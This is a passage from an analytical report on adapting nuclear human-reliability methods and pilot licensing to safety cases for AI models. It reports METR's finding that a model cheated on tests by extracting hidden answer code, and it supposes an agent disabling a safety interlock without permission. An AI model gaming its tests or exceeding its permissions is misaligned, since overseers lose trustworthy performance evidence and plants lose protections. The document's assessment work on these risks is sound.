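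THERP's diagnosis curve gives the crew's probability of failure for each amount of time available. METR's results give a model's probability of failure for each task length, so an assessor could read them in a similar way. But the time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and a safety case needs a much lower failure probability. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 11.3 hours and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. It would fail 1% of the time on tasks that take a person about seven minutes, and 0.1% of the time on tasks that take about 40 seconds. The slope is invented, but the example shows how short tasks may have to be for a model with a long time horizon to be as reliable as a crew.

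Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty for some kinds of work. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. But their scores for extracting structured data hardly changed with length, while their scores in another category fell by half. A curve for coding tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model would run a reactor.

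#### Eleven hours or 270?

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended mainly on how the testers scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

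| How METR scores an attempt that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Estimates of shorter horizons can also be imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

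Bell and Swain count deliberate shortcuts as human error, which gives METR's usual rule a precedent in HRA. In a plant, however, one rule may not be enough. Suppose an agent restores cooling by disabling a safety interlock without permission. The fuel stays cool, so this counts as a success in the event tree, but the plant has lost a protection it may need in the next accident. The assessor should estimate two probabilities, one for failing to restore cooling and one for taking a forbidden action. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example of an airline agent that changes the right customer's booking without first verifying the customer's identity.

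For a narrow task, engineers can settle these definitions before testing starts. They must then check that the scoring program recognises every kind of failure they have defined. If it misses one kind, 30,000 runs with no recorded failure provide no evidence about that kind, and undetected cheating will count as success. Scoring mistakes are common in existing tests. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service test because other researchers had found errors in them. Lia and Dipta cite an audit of another test that counted empty responses as successes.

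### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety requirements are too strict to verify with any practical test. On a commercial aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Testers cannot establish such a rate, as *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system. The 3/*n* bound would require three billion hours.

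A developer could run a million copies of a model in simulation and reach a billion hours in six weeks, but those hours would contain only the conditions built into the simulator. In the talk slides *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby says engineers can manage about 100,000 hours of testing, and does not think that even realistic simulations can close the gap.

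#### What design knowledge adds

Aircraft systems meet the requirement because engineers do not rely on tests alone. They also examine the requirements, the design and the code, which gives them some confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. Rushby expresses the effect in a formula. Let *q* be the probability that the system has no faults, and *f* the chance that a faulty system fails in any given hour. Then:

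P(no failure in *n* hours) = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)^*n*

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but *q* stays the same. If engineers are 95% confident that the system has no faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 0.95.

Tests and experience then deal with the remaining 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, with this prior confidence, *n* hours without a failure justify expecting about another 10*n* without one. A new type of aircraft might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few are in service. Engineers can support that first year with 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, and the year's record then helps to support the second.

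Engineers have little basis for estimating *q* for a learned model because, as Rushby points out, it has no explicit requirements or visible design to check. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suspect that such a model may not qualify for the tenfold multiplier. If so, the same test result would justify a much weaker prediction for an opaque model than for conventional software with a checked design.

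#### Nobody asks this of a crew

Defenders of opaque AI can reply that human operators never meet such a standard either. Kelly and Boring put the average human error rate at one in 100 to 1,000 tries. The billion-hour requirement applies to catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, not to every mistake a pilot might make. If a model replaces a crew whose human error probability (HEP) in the event tree was 0.01, about 300 error-free runs on separate, realistic scenarios would support the same figure for the model.

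This is a good reply if the model does only what the crew did and the plant's other protections remain in place. Regulators also limit the credit a plant can claim for its operators, and could do the same for a model. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend relying on the model as little as possible. They propose adding a guard, a simpler, conventionally engineered system that checks the model's actions and intervenes when one is unsafe. Engineers can examine the guard's design, so they can rely on it for claims that nobody can test for the model.

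The reply is weaker for jobs in which people make frequent small errors but rarely cause a serious accident. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate for American drivers at a little over ten per billion miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a self-driving car would have to drive almost 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse. Human drivers don't have to pass such a test, because decades of accident records show how often people in general crash. A new model has no such record, and a long record for an earlier version may not apply to it.

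## Dependence between operators and limits on the credit they receive

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards is valid only if they fail independently. When they do, combining them greatly reduces the testing needed to support a low failure rate. By the 3/*n* rule, a single model needs about 30,000 clean runs to support a failure probability of one in 10,000. Two models need only about 300 clean runs each to support a failure probability of no more than one in 100, and 0.01 × 0.01 is also one in 10,000.

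HRA analysts have long dealt with dependence, in which one human failure makes a second more likely. For example, a technician may wrongly leave a valve shut and a colleague may miss the error because both read the same misprinted procedure, or because the colleague trusts the technician and barely looks. Two-person rules against sabotage also assume that the second person will not fail for the same reason as the first.

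### THERP's five levels

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula for the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed. In these formulas, *N* is the second person's basic HEP, the chance of failing if the first person has no influence. The last two columns apply the formulas to the valve example, in which the technician leaves the valve shut with a probability of 0.008 and a checker working independently would miss the error one time in ten.

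| Dependence | Chance that the second person also fails | With *N* = 0.1 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0012 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.0018 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0044 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.008 |

An independent check makes the error ten times less likely to survive. With high dependence, the same check doesn't even halve it.

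Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the three middle formulas are weighted averages of *N* and 1. The weight on 1 is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. The chance of a second failure cannot fall below that weight, however careful the checker is. A checker who misses one error in 1,000 would reduce the probability of the valve error to 0.000008 if independent, but only to about 0.0004 at low dependence. A plant with a reasonably good checker may therefore gain more from making the check independent than from finding a better checker.

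#### What sets the level

SPAR-H uses THERP's levels of dependence and assigns one based on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew receives new cues in between. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, attributes dependence to the operators' mindset. A crew that misunderstands the situation during one action may still misunderstand it during the next.

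The NRC wants the analyst to treat two human failures in the same accident sequence as dependent only if there is a reason to, such as a misleading instrument or a diagnosis that both actions rely on. The analyst then looks for anything that might correct the crew's misunderstanding, including different people, a different location or new information. Time can also help, although ten minutes may make no difference in a case where a change of shift would.

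Poor training or high stress can also make several failures more likely at once. An analyst can allow for this by raising the HEP for each action, but that does not account for a mistaken belief that persists from one action to the next. Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues raised a similar concern after analysing American plant events. In *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis*, they concluded that the errors of commission most in need of better modelling are those that lead to further human errors.

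#### Weights without data

The weights of 5%, 14% and 50% have no documented basis. According to Yang and Park, the THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure these weights, with students starting up a simulated reactor. For one pair of actions, five of 15 students failed the first, and one of those five also failed the second, so the chance of a second failure was 0.2. Taking the basic HEP as 0.001, they calculated a weight of about 20%. Their eight example pairs gave weights from 20% to 100%.

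The weights are very uncertain because each estimate depends on only one or two students who failed both actions. All eight pairs of actions had at least one such student, and a pair with none would have had a weight of zero. Each student also performed both actions alone, so the results provide little evidence about how well one person checks another.

Analysts can also assume too much dependence. Most did at Halden, where they expected crews that had missed one deadline for feed-and-bleed cooling to miss the next.

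### A person and a model

The same formulas apply when an AI system checks a person. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, discusses a laboratory safety test whose designers judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that a model working beside a researcher need only catch some of the hazards the researcher misses. If the researcher misses 20%, the model misses 30%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 6%.

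That figure assumes zero dependence. With THERP's formulas, the researcher and the model together miss 6.7% of hazards at low dependence, 8% at moderate and 13% at high. The model still helps in each case, since the researcher alone would miss 20%, but at high dependence it removes only about a third of the missed hazards, compared with 70% at zero dependence.

The order of checking also matters. If the model inspects the laboratory first and the researcher reviews its findings, high dependence gives 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Complete dependence gives 30%, which is worse than the researcher working alone. This can happen if a researcher who would normally spot a hazard stops looking because the model raised no alarm. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous errors are correlated ones, such as when people defer to a model that is wrong.

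Radpour expects dependence to be low when the model only advises, because a model does not get tired or grow used to bad habits after months of routine work. This is plausible for lapses of attention, but less so for hazards that are hard for anyone to recognise. If the laboratory's notes leave out a source of static electricity, the model and a rested researcher may both overlook it.

Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support reduced the diagnostic error rate from 22% to 12%. That is a substantial benefit, but calculating how dependent the clinicians' and the AI's errors were would also require the AI's error rate when working alone.

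### Two models, or two copies of one

A company might instead use one model to check another, preferably from a different developer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether such models make different mistakes. They compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

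When two models both got a question wrong on the Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so random choices would match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Models from the same developer matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

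These percentages cannot go straight into THERP's formulas, which need the probability that the second model fails when the first has failed. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both have failed. Their figure matters most to a plant that runs two models and calls a person when the models disagree. If the Helm result held there, the models would agree in 60% of their joint errors, and no one would be called.

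Some of the agreement may be due to mistakes in the answer key, since two accurate models that both give the right answer will then both be marked wrong. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and answering exam questions is very different from controlling a reactor. Still, the link between accuracy and similarity gives little reason to expect that better models will be more independent. A separate study by Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

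Shared mistakes also affect testing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An assessor who lets a model score 30,000 test runs could therefore miss the failures that the scoring model shares.

#### Copies of the same model

Two copies of a model have the same parameters, so they share anything the model learned wrongly. They may still act differently, because most models generate text partly at random. A second copy can therefore catch an error that arose by chance, but it offers little protection against an error that the situation causes.

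The office-work test by Li and colleagues indicates roughly how large this effect is. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks every time, so all its failures fell on the other 52.5%, where its average failure rate was 0.335 ÷ 0.525, or about 0.64. If one copy failed a task, a second copy would fail it too at least 60% of the time, compared with the overall failure rate of 33.5% if their failures were independent. In THERP's terms, that is close to high dependence or above it.

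A third or fourth copy would help even less. In machinery, engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components that were meant to back each other up. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the regulator ONR, warns that duplicates cannot protect against shared design or software errors. Under these principles, the possibility of a common fault limits the reliability a company can claim, no matter how many duplicates it installs. The remedy is to use components that differ in design and operation and to keep them apart.

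Human crews also have common causes of failure. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, had all learned to worry about overfilling the reactor system. But people on different shifts have had different experiences, and a newcomer may question what the others take for granted. A new copy of a model has the same background as the other copies unless the developer gives it a different one.

### Minimum values for human error

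A safety case "credits" an operator when it relies on that person to act. Because dependence is hard to estimate, nuclear regulators limit how much credit a series of human actions can receive.

Consider an accident sequence that requires three human failures, each with an HEP of 0.01. Multiplying the HEPs as if the failures were independent gives a probability of one in a million. If each failure is instead moderately dependent on the one before, the probability is about 0.00023, more than 200 times higher. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) warns that assuming independence can remove a whole accident sequence from the PRA, because analysts discard sequences whose frequency falls below a set value.

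The NRC suggests that the joint probability of all the human failures in one sequence should not be less than about 0.00001, or one in 100,000, unless the analyst can justify a lower value. At such low probabilities, unmodelled events such as a heart attack begin to matter. Whaley and colleagues give a similar reason for setting a minimum on single human error probabilities (HEPs). Most HEPs for actions after an accident begins are much higher, between 0.1 and 0.0001.

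The agency's current handbook keeps the same minimum for joint HEPs and also recommends it for any single human failure event. The NRC explains that the joint minimum was mainly meant to make analysts consider dependence. Analysts can use a lower joint value if they have good reason to believe the failures are almost independent.

A single human error probability (HEP) can be as low as one in a million, but only if the operators know the response well and have practised it, have a great deal of time, many cues and a light workload, and follow procedures that lead them to check whether their actions are working. An HRA expert must also confirm the reasoning.

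Analysts set these minimums by judgement rather than measurement. EPRI, the research institute of the American power industry, reported no consensus on how to set them, then proposed its own values. A minimum can also hide useful differences, because an engineer cannot use the joint HEP to choose between two control-room designs that both receive 0.00001. But it does prevent a company from claiming extreme reliability simply by listing more people who might notice a problem.

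### The first 30 minutes

British regulators also limit when a safety case can rely on operators. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) states that a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after the control room learns that a safety system is required. If a fault develops faster than that, safety systems should start automatically.

ONR's reason for the 30 minutes is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. It does not base the figure on measurements of how long operators need. The rule also encourages designers to build systems large enough to protect the plant while the crew works out what has happened.

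In the earlier example, the crew had 30 minutes before the fuel overheated and needed ten of them to start the backup cooling. Their HEP under THERP was about 0.012. Under ONR's rule, the safety case could not assume that the crew would act sooner than 30 minutes after the alarm, so the backup would start ten minutes too late. Without a special justification, the plant would need to start the backup automatically.

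This restriction applies to design-basis analysis, which uses cautious assumptions to check that the plant can survive a defined set of faults. A PRA uses realistic timings, so it can still include the crew's chance of acting sooner. The same operator may therefore receive no credit in one part of a safety case and some credit in another.

The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly suggests a minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant, as an example for cautious analyses. European regulators also use 30 minutes, but count from the event that starts the accident rather than from the alarm.

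One exception ONR gives is a crane driver who is already controlling the load, receives a clear alarm and only has to stop the crane. If an existing plant cannot meet the rule, the company must show why automatic protection is not reasonably practicable and that the crew has enough time to act, with some to spare. The required action should be simple, and the crew should practise it regularly.

### Automatic protection

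Even after 30 minutes, ONR generally prefers an automatic safety system to an operator. In an example from another of its guides, an alarm sounds when a reading reaches a level marked "High", and ONR allows the operator to correct the problem. If the reading reaches "High High", a separate safety system acts automatically.

Suppose the operator fails to respond one time in 100 and the automatic system fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together one time in 100,000. But if both rely on the same gauge, and the gauge sticks one time in 1,000, the chance that neither works rises to about one in 1,000, and the operator adds almost no protection. For the most important safety systems, ONR's draft principles therefore call for diverse ways of detecting a fault, preferably by measuring different quantities.

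Operators should be able to start a safety system, but not to stop one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. This rule limits the harm from crew errors like the one at Three Mile Island, whereas a low human error probability (HEP) would only make such errors seem unlikely.

Together, these rules narrow the second premise of the argument from operators. Regulators accept people in safety roles, but they have much more confidence in the plant than in the crew. They usually accept only modest claims about what the crew will do, and they require other protection where a human mistake would be most serious.

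### An equally limited claim for an AI system

An AI developer who relies on this precedent should therefore make an equally modest claim. For the backup cooling system, the developer might claim that after a loss of normal cooling, with at least two water-level gauges working, the model fails to start the backup within ten minutes at most once in 100 occasions. About 300 runs without a failure, on separate, realistic scenarios, could support that figure. If fewer than two gauges worked, the crew would take over.

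The plant would also need an automatic system that started the cooling if the model did not. Suppose this system fails on one occasion in 1,000 and uses its own gauges. With one loss of normal cooling every ten years, and leaving aside pump failures, the two safeguards would both fail about once in a million years:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per year

If the model were ten times less reliable than the developer claimed, the figure would be 0.00001. If it failed every time, the figure would be 0.0001. The company can therefore state how high the figure could go if the claim about the model is wrong. This holds only if the worst the model can do is fail to start the cooling. A model that could also switch off the automatic system might disable both safeguards at once, so engineers would have to make switching it off physically impossible or block the model from doing so with simple, separately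 checked equipment.

The claimed failure probability would also need a lower limit. A model cannot have a heart attack as a human operator can, but its server can lose power, its network connection can fail, and a faulty update can reach every copy on the same day. If the server is unavailable for one hour in 1,000, a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000 is too low, however well the model does in tests. The safety case should treat copies of one model as a single safeguard unless the developer has evidence that they fail independently.

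#### Does the 30-minute rule make sense for a machine?

A developer could reasonably object to copying the time rule. ONR wants to give startled people time to think, but a model can read every alarm within seconds. If the model performs as well in the first minute as in the thirtieth, the original reason for the rule does not apply.

However, because of the rule, a model used in the first 30 minutes would usually replace a simple automatic system, such as one that starts a pump when the pressure drops, rather than a human crew. Engineers can inspect that system's design and test each of its few functions. The model would have to be a better choice than this equipment, and its opacity would count against it even if it outperformed every operator. Under ONR's draft principles, safety systems should avoid complexity, and the reliability that a company claims for a component should take account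 of how novel it is and how much relevant experience exists.

A more suitable restriction for a model would depend on the situation rather than on elapsed time. The safety case could give the model no credit when a reading is missing, when the task is longer than any in the tests, or when a mistake would leave no time for another safeguard to work. Assessors could relax these limits as they gained evidence, as ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks such as stopping a crane.

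Many proposed uses of AI agents would not fit within such limits. An agent that manages a company's computer network may have permission to change thousands of settings, including the ones that control its own access, and there may be no separate system to reverse a bad change in time. A developer seeking a regulator's approval for that arrangement is asking for more trust in the agent than a reactor crew receives.

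## Pilot licensing and assumptions about crew response

An airliner's crew cannot take 30 minutes to think just after takeoff. Pilots sometimes have to act within seconds, and often no separate system will save the aircraft if they act wrongly. Aviation therefore relies more heavily on its operators than nuclear power does, so licensed pilots may be a better precedent for AI than reactor crews.

*To Certify or Qualify AI*, by Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber, compares how regulators approve aircraft and pilots. A manufacturer must show that an aircraft's design is safe in every environment where it may operate, and each aircraft must match the approved design. The approval lasts as long as the owner maintains the aircraft, although a major alteration requires a new one. A pilot has no approved design to match, and examiners can test only a sample of the endless situations a pilot might face.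 They repeat the tests every year because nobody can tell objectively whether a pilot has changed.

The best-known test is the check ride, in which an examiner watches the pilot deal with events such as an engine failure, often in a simulator. To obtain an airline licence in the United States, most new airline pilots must also have 1,500 hours of flying experience, pass a written examination and hold a medical certificate. The airline then trains them on a particular aircraft and keeps checking them. An examiner's few hours of observation therefore add to a record that other people have built up over years.

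Military aviation also assesses aircraft and pilots differently. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, describes naval clearance of an aircraft as an engineering process and the qualification of its pilot as largely a matter of trust. A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's judgement in abnormal situations.

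### The 1% rule

Medical checks are the part of pilot licensing closest to a PRA. Under the "1% rule", a professional pilot is unfit to fly if the risk of sudden incapacitation, for example by a heart attack, is more than 1% a year. Slides from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, derive this limit from a target of no more than one fatal accident, from any cause, in 10 million flying hours. Any single system, such as the engines or the pilots, is allowed a tenth of that risk. Most of the risk from pilots comes from their errors, so illness is allowed only a tenth of the pilots' share, or one fatal accident in a billion hours.

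A limit of 1% a year meets this target if two further assumptions hold. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out the calculation in *Refreshing the "1% Rule"* and update its values:

| Quantity | Original value | Updated value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pilot is incapacitated in a given hour | 1 in a million | 1.17 in a million |
| Share of the flight in which this is critical | 0.1 | 0.03 |
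| Chance that the second pilot then fails to take control | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fatal accidents per billion hours (product of the above) | 1 | 0.35 |

The figure in the first row is 1% divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 1.1 in a million. This assumes that a pilot is equally likely to fall ill at any hour, in the air or at home. The critical part of a flight is below 1,500 feet, where the second pilot has little time to react.

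The weakest value is the probability that the second pilot fails to take over. It is based on a single simulator study from 1984, in which this happened once in 400 incapacitations (0.0025). The rule uses 0.01 because crews in a simulator expect something to happen. It also assumes that a second pilot never fails during the rest of the flight. If one failed once in 10,000 incapacitations in that part of the flight, the updated accident rate would rise by about a third.

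Records of real flights partly support the rule. A study by DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, summarised in the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, counted about 0.6 medical events per million flight hours among American airline pilots from 1993 to 1998. The events affected 47 flights and led to two non-fatal accidents. That is about one accident in 25 events, whereas the rule expects one fatal accident in 1,000. The figures are compatible, but two accidents are far too few to confirm the rule's value. Australian data support the emphasis on the second pilot. The country's accident investigator, the ATSB, found ten fatal accidents after a pilot fell ill or became incapacitated, all on single-pilot flights.

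European regulators adopted the 1% limit, while Canada allows 2%, or 5% for a pilot who flies with a specially certified safety copilot. The FAA had not used the rule by 2023. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas calculate that, with the updated values, a 2% limit would still keep fatal accidents below one per billion hours.

The rule lets each pilot be 1,000 times less reliable than the target requires, because a second pilot is present and the critical part of a flight is short. It therefore depends on the two pilots not falling ill together. Stomach illness, usually from food poisoning, was the most common medical event in the Australian data. Because a shared meal could make both pilots ill, many airlines have them eat different meals. Similarly, if an airline replaced both pilots with copies of one model, a faulty update could make both copies fail. The second pilot must also be able to reach the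 controls, which the captain could not do on the Germanwings flight that crashed in 2015.

An assessor could apply the same calculation to the chance that the computer running a model stops working, which engineers can measure without understanding the model. But a stopped computer, like a collapsed pilot, is usually easy to recognise. A second pilot may take much longer to notice that a colleague has misunderstood the situation, and may share the misunderstanding.

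### Errors in the cockpit and the control tower

Airlines carry out line operations safety audits (LOSA) to learn about pilots' mistakes. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the difficulties crews face, the errors they make and how they deal with both. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observers see. Audits typically find at least one error on most flights, and most of these errors have no consequences.

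An audit counts flights as well as errors, so it gives the number of opportunities for error, which event reports leave out. It also records what crews do in everyday work, while a check ride mainly tests what they can do when an examiner asks. However, crews may be more careful when an observer is present, and a few hundred ordinary flights will include hardly any serious emergencies. An AI developer could record every action a model takes in service without an observer, but would still have few emergencies to study.

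Air traffic control has gone further towards the nuclear approach. European air traffic organisations write safety cases for major changes to their systems. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, developed the Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA) to supply error probabilities for these safety cases. CARA works like HEART, but its task types, such as recognising that two aircraft are on conflicting paths, come from controllers' work.

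An analyst can therefore assign an HEP to a controller who might overlook a conflict. Airliner certification has usually treated pilots differently. FAA guidance has let manufacturers assume that trained pilots will respond appropriately to an aircraft system failure, provided that the design and its warnings minimise crew errors. In HRA terms, this assumption sets the HEP at zero.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

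Two accidents showed how much can depend on that assumption. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted if either of two sensors indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

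Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board lists four assumptions that Boeing made in its assessment:

- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
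- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. They led Boeing to rate the hazard as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection a design needs. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger the hazard.

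Boeing gathered behavioural evidence by putting pilots in an engineering simulator where the stabilizer moved as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the force on the control column and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement, so the pilots did not receive the other alerts that such a sensor would set off.

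#### What the crews faced

Three crews faced a faulty sensor in service. On each flight, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. MCAS began pushing the nose down once the crew retracted the flaps.

| Flight | The crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's flight before the accident | Countered several movements, then used cutout switches to stop the stabilizer motor | Landed |
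| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Used the cutout switches while the stabilizer still held the nose down, and later apparently turned the motor back on | Crashed, killing 157 people |

Even the crew that landed safely did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The captain turned the motor off, then back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned.

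Three flights are too few to estimate a human error probability (HEP), and other crews may have met the same fault without anyone recording it, but an HEP of zero was clearly wrong for this situation. Even if the HEP had been 0.01, the chance that at least two of three crews would lose their aircraft would have been about 0.0003.

The NTSB report's recommendations concern the certification process and do not assess the pilots' conduct. The agency concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. The Halden study found a similar weakness in HRA, when analysts gave too little weight to missing radiation readings. An ATHEANA analyst would at least have had to ask what else the cockpit would show when a sensor failed. According to the NTSB, a study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability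 of human error with a particular aircraft system.

All the pilots on these flights held licences, but their check rides had tested them on other emergencies. Boeing assumed that this evidence also applied to a failure none of them had practised. The case therefore weakens the precedent for AI. Regulators accepted pilots in this role, but a developer cannot infer from this that the evidence was good enough.

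#### What the rules now require

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Under two of them, manufacturers would have to revisit assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, first for the 737 MAX and then for other airliners. They would have to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. It wanted the FAA to require systems that help crews decide which problem to deal with first. The last recommendation was to alert foreign regulators.

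The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with redesigned software and additional pilot training. MCAS now compares both sensors and can act only once each time they detect a high angle of attack. The following month, Congress passed a law requiring newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help crews prioritise their actions. It later exempted the MAX models not yet certified, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

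Aviation still has no general equivalent of a human error probability (HEP) for pilots. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) makes designers responsible for making systems safe given the pilot behaviour they should expect. But it acknowledges that traditional methods for assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance.

### A check ride for AI

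Mark Roboff, who chaired an international committee on standards for AI in aviation, thinks pilot licensing is a useful model despite the opacity of neural networks. In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety* (2020), he observes that examiners do not monitor a pilot's neurons and could not interpret the readings if they did. Aviation developed flight schools and check rides because it had no physical way to judge whether someone could fly safely.

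Roboff adapts parts of pilot licensing to models rather than simply giving a model a pilot's exam. He compares ground school to training data, because the committee must decide whether the data represent the real world well enough. He compares the check ride to the simulators and procedures that testers use, which also need standards. A defender could add an equivalent of the 1,500 hours, such as a long period in which the model recommends actions to a human pilot but cannot carry them out.

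The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US Defense Department, had already worked out a licensing scheme in more detail. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) point out that an ordinary driver's licence does not cover buses or motorcycles, and that the licensing authority may consider the applicant's age, training and driving record as well as a road test. They propose licensing an autonomous system for particular missions in particular settings, and extending the licence as evidence accumulates.

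One of their examples is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route but has difficulty with strong winds and tall obstacles. Its first licence might cover only light winds over flat ground. Later licences could cover strong winds or tall obstacles separately, then both together. This resembles the restricted claim for a model that starts backup cooling only when at least two gauges are working.

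Testers would score the drone's behaviour against an independent standard, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. The standard need not specify the best route, because recognising that a vehicle is stuck is much easier than choosing a good path through rough terrain. Testers would gain confidence by seeing the system respond well to unfamiliar situations, as an instructor does with a trainee.

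In addition to testing, Tate and colleagues want developers to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has certain properties, and to monitor the system while it operates. Systems that keep learning would need periodic recertification. Developers of a large neural network might meet the testing and monitoring requirements, but they would find it much harder to prove how the network will behave.

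#### Road tests

Similarly, the researcher Henry Liu has proposed a driver's test for self-driving cars (Fortune, 2024). He expected companies ready for large-scale deployment to pass it easily and thought it would reduce resistance from cities, but acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. Such a test has the modest purpose of rejecting systems that lack basic competence.

Germany has begun to try out such an exam. The German testing association's release *Meilenstein autonomer Mobilität* (2026) describes a trial in which a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich drove itself through Berlin three times while three teams of examiners assessed it independently. The trial was meant to test the examination method, not to approve the vehicle. Under German law, a driverless vehicle first needs technical approval of its type and then separate approval for the area where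 it will operate. The road exam belongs to the second step and does not replace the engineering checks in the first.

ILS Stuttgart's *Trusting AI Pilots* takes the comparison with pilots more literally. It describes an "AI flight school" in which one program demonstrates manoeuvres and another examines the trainee. The examining program assesses, among other things, how far the aircraft strays from its target values and whether the control inputs are appropriate. The researchers intend the school to supplement software assurance and hope it will increase trust in AI pilots.

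Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) are also mainly concerned with trust. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, they suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. They may well be right, since most adults have taken a driving test and few have read a safety case. But a familiar exam could win public trust even if it predicted accidents badly, so a regulator needs separate evidence that systems that pass are safer than those that fail.

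### "Not as a human"

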